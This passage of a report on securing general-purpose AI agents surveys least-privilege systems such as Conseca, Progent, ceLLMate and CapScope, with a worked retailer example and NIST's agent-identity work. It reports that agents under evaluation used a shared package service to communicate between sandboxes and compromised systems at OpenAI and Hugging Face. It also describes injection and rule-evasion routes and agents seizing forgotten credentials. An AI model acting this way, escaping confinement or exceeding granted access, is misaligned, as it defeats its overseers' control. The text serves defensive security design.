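| New tool or wider right | Rule checks for that tool, and the scripted attacker, because the tool may combine badly with existing ones |
| New task source | Attacks through that source, including whether code gives its text the right trust level |
| New model | Attacks through every source, and utility with and without attack |
| New rule, login or database setting | Rule checks and the scripted attacker |

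A new model can also change the boundary itself if a model writes the rules or judges the calls. Sharma and colleagues tested Permission Assistant, which uses a model to predict whether a call should be allowed. When they replaced Claude Sonnet 5 with Claude Haiku 4.5, leakage rose from 8.1% to 12.9%, and the share of needed calls that got through fell from 96.1% to 82.2%. A gate that runs only on fixed, hand-written rules treats a given call the same way whichever model the agent uses, so its results against the scripted attacker remain valid.

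The retailer may not always know when its model has changed, because a model's name doesn't identify an exact version, as Singh and Srinivasa note about the one they used. Running a small, fixed set of attacks and ordinary tasks every week would help reveal unannounced changes.

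## Why general-purpose agents are harder to bound

The retailer could write templates for its support agent because it knew the agent's job. It had a month of closed tickets to read, four kinds of task to describe and a short list of named tools. Suppose this invented retailer now gives every employee a general assistant with access to a browser, email, files and the company's code. In one morning, Dana might ask it to compare courier prices, tidy a spreadsheet and find out why a web page loads slowly. The retailer can't write templates in advance for requests it hasn't anticipated.

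A fixed set of rights suits a general-purpose agent poorly because different tasks need different rights. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* gives the example of a coding assistant that connects to GitHub, a site for storing and managing code, with a common type of access token. The assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository (code project) its user can open. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools in that repository. A token limited to that access would be much safer, but the user may next ask the assistant to fix a failing build, which requires permission to write code.

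Christodorescu and colleagues describe four difficulties in applying ordinary computer security to general-purpose agents: the trusted part of the system includes a model, the rules depend on the request, there is no clean layer at which to enforce them, and instructions from outside sources are often legitimate.

### A model in the trusted part of the system

A system's trusted computing base is the set of components its security relies on. In an ordinary computer, this includes a processor feature that prevents memory marked as data from being run as a program. Engineers can rely on this feature because it works every time. If it worked only 99 times in 100, an attacker could keep trying until it failed. A language model that makes security decisions has this weakness. Christodorescu and colleagues add that nobody can prove a model will always enforce a policy, and that attackers can search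 systematically for harmless-looking inputs that get past it.

The retailer kept the model out of this position by having ordinary code decide which of the model's calls may run. But a general assistant needs new rules for each new request, and usually another model has to write them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a later paper from largely the same group, argues that organisations should treat the model as an untrusted component. It acknowledges that using a model to write the rules reintroduces the uncertainty, because code can enforce rules exactly even if nobody has shown that they are the right ones.

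Capable agents may also break through the code that confines them. The same paper describes OpenAI agents running in separate sandboxes during internal training and evaluation, with some safeguards switched off. The agents found that a shared service for downloading software packages would also make other internet requests, and they used it to communicate between sandboxes. While working on their tasks, they compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No outside attacker directed them. A general assistant depends on many shared services, and the organisation has to check what else an agent could use each one to do.

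### Rights that change with each request

In Christodorescu and colleagues' GitLab example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 and then to summarise it. Summarising requires only reading, so the agent's rights have to change between the two requests, when it has already read the issue and has text from strangers in its context.

Clearing an agent's context before setting its rights for a new task is safe, but the agent forgets the conversation. Keeping the context and adding the new rights to the old ones is convenient, but the agent can still post comments while it summarises text that may be hostile. Replacing the old rights is better, because the agent can no longer comment once it starts the summary. This doesn't help if the user then says "post that summary on the issue", because the agent needs its commenting rights back and its context may now contain injected instructions.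 Code can restrict the comment to that issue, but it can't easily tell whether the summary is honest.

Christodorescu and colleagues want rules written in languages that a program can analyse to work out how each new rule changes the agent's total rights. Progent's solver already does part of this by comparing new rules with old ones.

### Writing rules from the request

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a Google research system in which a model writes the rules before the agent starts work. The model receives the user's request, the tools' documentation and any context the developer has decided to trust, such as file names and email addresses. It doesn't see the text of any emails. For each operation, it writes a condition and a human-readable reason, and ordinary code enforces the conditions.

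In one example, Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work email. The generated rules forbid deleting mail and are meant to allow sending only from Alice, to addresses at the company's domain, with "urgent" in the subject line. Even this short example contains two mistakes, which code would enforce reliably. As printed, the sending rule accepts any address that contains the company's domain, including one at an attacker's longer domain that starts the same way. It also blocks a sensible reply if the subject line lacks "urgent".

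Tsai and Bagdasarian compared Conseca with two fixed policies on 20 email and file tasks, using Gemini 1.5 Pro. They averaged the task figures over five trials.

| Rules | Tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed: no changes of any kind | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

To test for inappropriate actions, the researchers planted an email from an employee asking for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to be forwarded. Without rules, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to do what urgent emails requested. This is promising, but one planted email is a weak test, and the results don't show how many of the generated rules were wrong.

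Progent's rules have had more testing. On AgentDojo, the rules Progent's model wrote from only the request and the tool list, before any updates, let 2.5% of attacks succeed. But as tests by Sharma and colleagues showed, a low attack success rate doesn't mean the rules are tight or that they let the agent do its work.

Vague requests cause a deeper problem. If a user tells the agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email, Conseca's rule-writer can't tailor its rules to those tasks, because it isn't allowed to read the email. It can write narrow rules that stop the agent from doing the work, or broad rules that give little protection. Letting it read the email would help it write better rules, but then anyone who can get text into that email could influence the rules. Even trusted context carries some risk, because an email address could itself contain instructions, as Tsai and Bagdasarian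 point out.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* objects that Conseca's guarantees depend on the rule-writer being safe. It also warns that a hijacked agent could plan its way around the rules. For example, the agent might reach the attacker's goal through a series of permitted steps.

Later systems also try to settle an agent's rights before it reads anything untrusted. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents CapScope, a system for coding tasks. Before any repository text or tool output is available, a model predicts the most authority the task could need, and code turns this prediction into a ceiling for the whole task. When the agent hands work to a helper agent, it proposes how much of that authority the helper should get. Another system, PAuth, splits a request into parts and derives precise rights for each. Surapani and colleagues warn that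 the split can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended.

MiniScope chooses from existing OAuth permissions. It works out which ones include others, assigns weights, and finds the set with the lowest total weight that covers the task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope's paper doesn't discuss whether there is only one best set. For example, an agent could find a meeting time by reading either the user's calendar or the inbox. Neither permission includes the other, so which one counts as "least" depends on the weights somebody assigned.

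### Agents that click and type

All of these systems rely on each tool having a clear meaning. But a browser agent's tools are clicks and keystrokes, and a click at a given point on the screen may open an email or delete it, depending on the page. Rules about these actions are also easy to get round. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) report blocking an agent from going directly to the discussion site Hacker News. The agent could still reach it by searching on DuckDuckGo and clicking the result.

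ceLLMate enforces rules on the requests that the browser sends to websites. An agent may have many ways to place an order, but they all end in the same kind of request to the shop's server. The system works in four steps:

1. The site's owner publishes an "agent sitemap", which lists the site's requests and names the action each one performs, such as viewing a cart or placing an order.
2. The owner or another trusted party writes a set of rules for those actions. One might allow an order only up to a maximum amount.
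3. A model picks the fewest rules that cover the user's request, fills in details such as the amount, and shows the result to the user for confirmation.
4. A browser extension checks every request and blocks those that the chosen rules don't allow.

The model in step 3 receives only the user's request and the prepared rules, so web pages can't influence its choice. An agent with a $50 price limit could still buy two carts worth $49 each, so ceLLMate can also count orders.

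Choosing from prepared rules is easier than writing new ones. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 picked exactly the right rules in 94.4% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of site. On 32 retail tasks that also needed an amount or similar detail, they got both the rules and the details right in 81.3% to 96.9% of tasks. The mistakes included granting too much permission as well as too little. In one case, a model confused a wishlist with a shopping cart.

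To test enforcement, Meng and colleagues replaced the agent with 12 scripts, each pursuing a different attack goal on GitLab, such as deleting a project or adding the attacker's login key. The rules allowed only reading and writing issues, and ceLLMate blocked all 12 scripts because each needed an action outside those rules. A hijacked agent could still copy a secret into a comment, because ceLLMate doesn't examine the content of permitted comments. The checks added 7.25% to 15% to the time taken by a series of page loads, and longer sitemaps caused more delay.

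The main obstacle is that website owners must write the sitemaps and update them when their sites change. Meng and colleagues expect owners to do this to protect their users, and compare the work to writing documentation for programmers. They wrote a GitLab sitemap by hand that covers 51 operations. Owners have little reason to start until many agents use sitemaps, so an organisation will probably benefit most from mapping its own web applications. The retailer could map its order system and keep the assistant's browser away from other sites where employees are signed in.

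ceLLMate is also a poor fit for an assistant that may be asked for anything. It refuses a request to "purchase a coffee maker" because the user hasn't named a site. It handles single requests and not conversations, so the follow-up question about issue 745 is beyond it. It doesn't cover WebSockets, a type of connection that many sites use for live updates. It also assumes that no hostile extension is running in the same browser, which is exactly what the attack on Claude for Chrome required.

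### Instructions the agent ought to follow

Agents need some of the instructions they find in outside text, such as documentation on how to call a service. Browsers face a similar problem when a page loads scripts from other companies, but they can identify where each script came from and limit what it can access. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that agents can't reliably do either.

An instruction's origin alone is a poor test of whether an agent should follow it. Alibaba Cloud's service sent agents instructions that no customer had asked for, while a stranger's bug report may contain the steps an agent needs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed documentation could justify looser restrictions if a written policy permits them. The signature proves who wrote the document, but the instructions in it may still be wrong or harmful.

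Scope, meaning whether the instruction fits what the user asked for, is more useful. In the Conseca test, it was proper for the agent to follow an employee's emailed instruction when the user had asked it to perform the tasks in urgent emails, but improper to follow the same email when the user had asked it to sort the mail. However, a vague request sets almost no scope.

Code can check an instruction's effect by examining the resulting tool call, without interpreting the instruction's text. Opening a second issue in the same project usually does little harm, while creating a new access token could do a lot. This check misses harm done through permitted actions, such as posting a comment that contains a secret.

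In a sensible policy, the user's request sets the limits on what the agent may do. Outside text may influence what the agent does within those limits, but only a source with enough authority may widen them. Code then checks each tool call against the limits.

Suppose a buyer at the retailer asks the assistant to return 40 faulty kettles by following the supplier's returns procedure. The procedure may determine which form the agent fills in and which photographs it attaches. If the procedure also calls for a list of the customers who bought the kettles, the code blocks the request because the buyer's request doesn't cover customer data. A false procedure could still send the kettles to the wrong warehouse, so the code should compare the address with the supplier's record.

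### Many narrow agents or one broad one

The retailer could avoid much of this difficulty by giving its staff several narrow agents instead of a general assistant. Each would have a known job, fixed rules and its own tests. An attacker who hijacked the agent that compares courier prices would find no customer records.

But every narrow agent needs a login, rules, tests and an owner, and unusual requests fit none of these agents. Some jobs also pass from one agent to another. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies how permissions held by different agents in an organisation can combine, even across departments. Alhindi's invoice team failed because permissions combined in this way.

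A broad agent with separate rights for each task can handle unusual requests and jobs that cross departments. The organisation also has one place to check and log its actions. But the system that issues those rights must be able to grant anything the agent might need, so a mistake there can expose far more than a mistake in one narrow agent. Long runs are also more prone to label creep. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, if the system starts with narrow rights and asks the user for each extension, users are likely to approve broad ones just to get on with their work.

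That paper proposes giving the agent a small set of permanent rights and letting it borrow others for a limited time, up to a maximum set by the agent's owner. Each loan has a price, which the agent can see while it plans. In the suggested scale, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. The price also depends on a multiplier,

s = 1 / (1 − φ),

where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already has. If the forbidden combination is the three properties in the Rule of Two, a session with one of them has a multiplier of 1.5, and a session with two has a multiplier of 3. The system refuses to grant the third at any price. Returning a right doesn't lower φ, because the agent may still have what it read in its context.

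Each action uses up part of a budget that refills over time. Code outside the model enforces the budget, so a hijacked agent that ignores how much each action uses still runs out. Nobody has tested this design, and the paper leaves open whether models would reliably take these amounts into account.

Most organisations will probably want both narrow and broad agents. Suppose the retailer's staff send 200 requests a day, and 150 of them fall into five familiar kinds. If a model chooses the rights for all 200 and gets 5% of them wrong, close to the worst rate for choosing rules in the ceLLMate tests, the retailer has ten wrong sets of rights a day. If five narrow agents with fixed rules take the familiar requests, the broad agent handles only the other 50, and the expected number of wrong sets falls to 2.5.

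Because some of those wrong sets will be too broad and may go unnoticed, the retailer should let only the narrow agents handle payments, customer records and messages to outsiders. It can use the broad agent's log to see which unusual requests have become common enough to need their own narrow agent.

### NIST's open question

In their February 2026 concept paper for NIST, Booth and colleagues asked industry how to establish least privilege for an agent whose "required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed". They also asked whether an organisation can update an agent's permissions when the agent's context changes, for example when it gains new tools. The planned project covers agents that organisations run themselves, not external agents from untrusted sources. It is meant to end with a practice guide that includes example systems built from commercial products.

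*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August blog post that draws on those responses, warns that agents with broad access may try several routes to a goal and use unexpected tools or data. Even a tightly restricted agent may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. The post recommends short-lived credentials with narrow permissions and points to existing standards such as Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension for requesting more specific rights than ordinary scopes allow. These standards can express a narrow right, but the organisation must first work out what the task needs.

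NIST published a second post in the series, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), on 27 October. By mid-November, its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, had announced a summary of the comments and an online resource hub on the project page for *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and was now accepting feedback on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the centre now uses on the page in place of "AI".) The centre has not yet drafted the project description, and the practice guide will come later.
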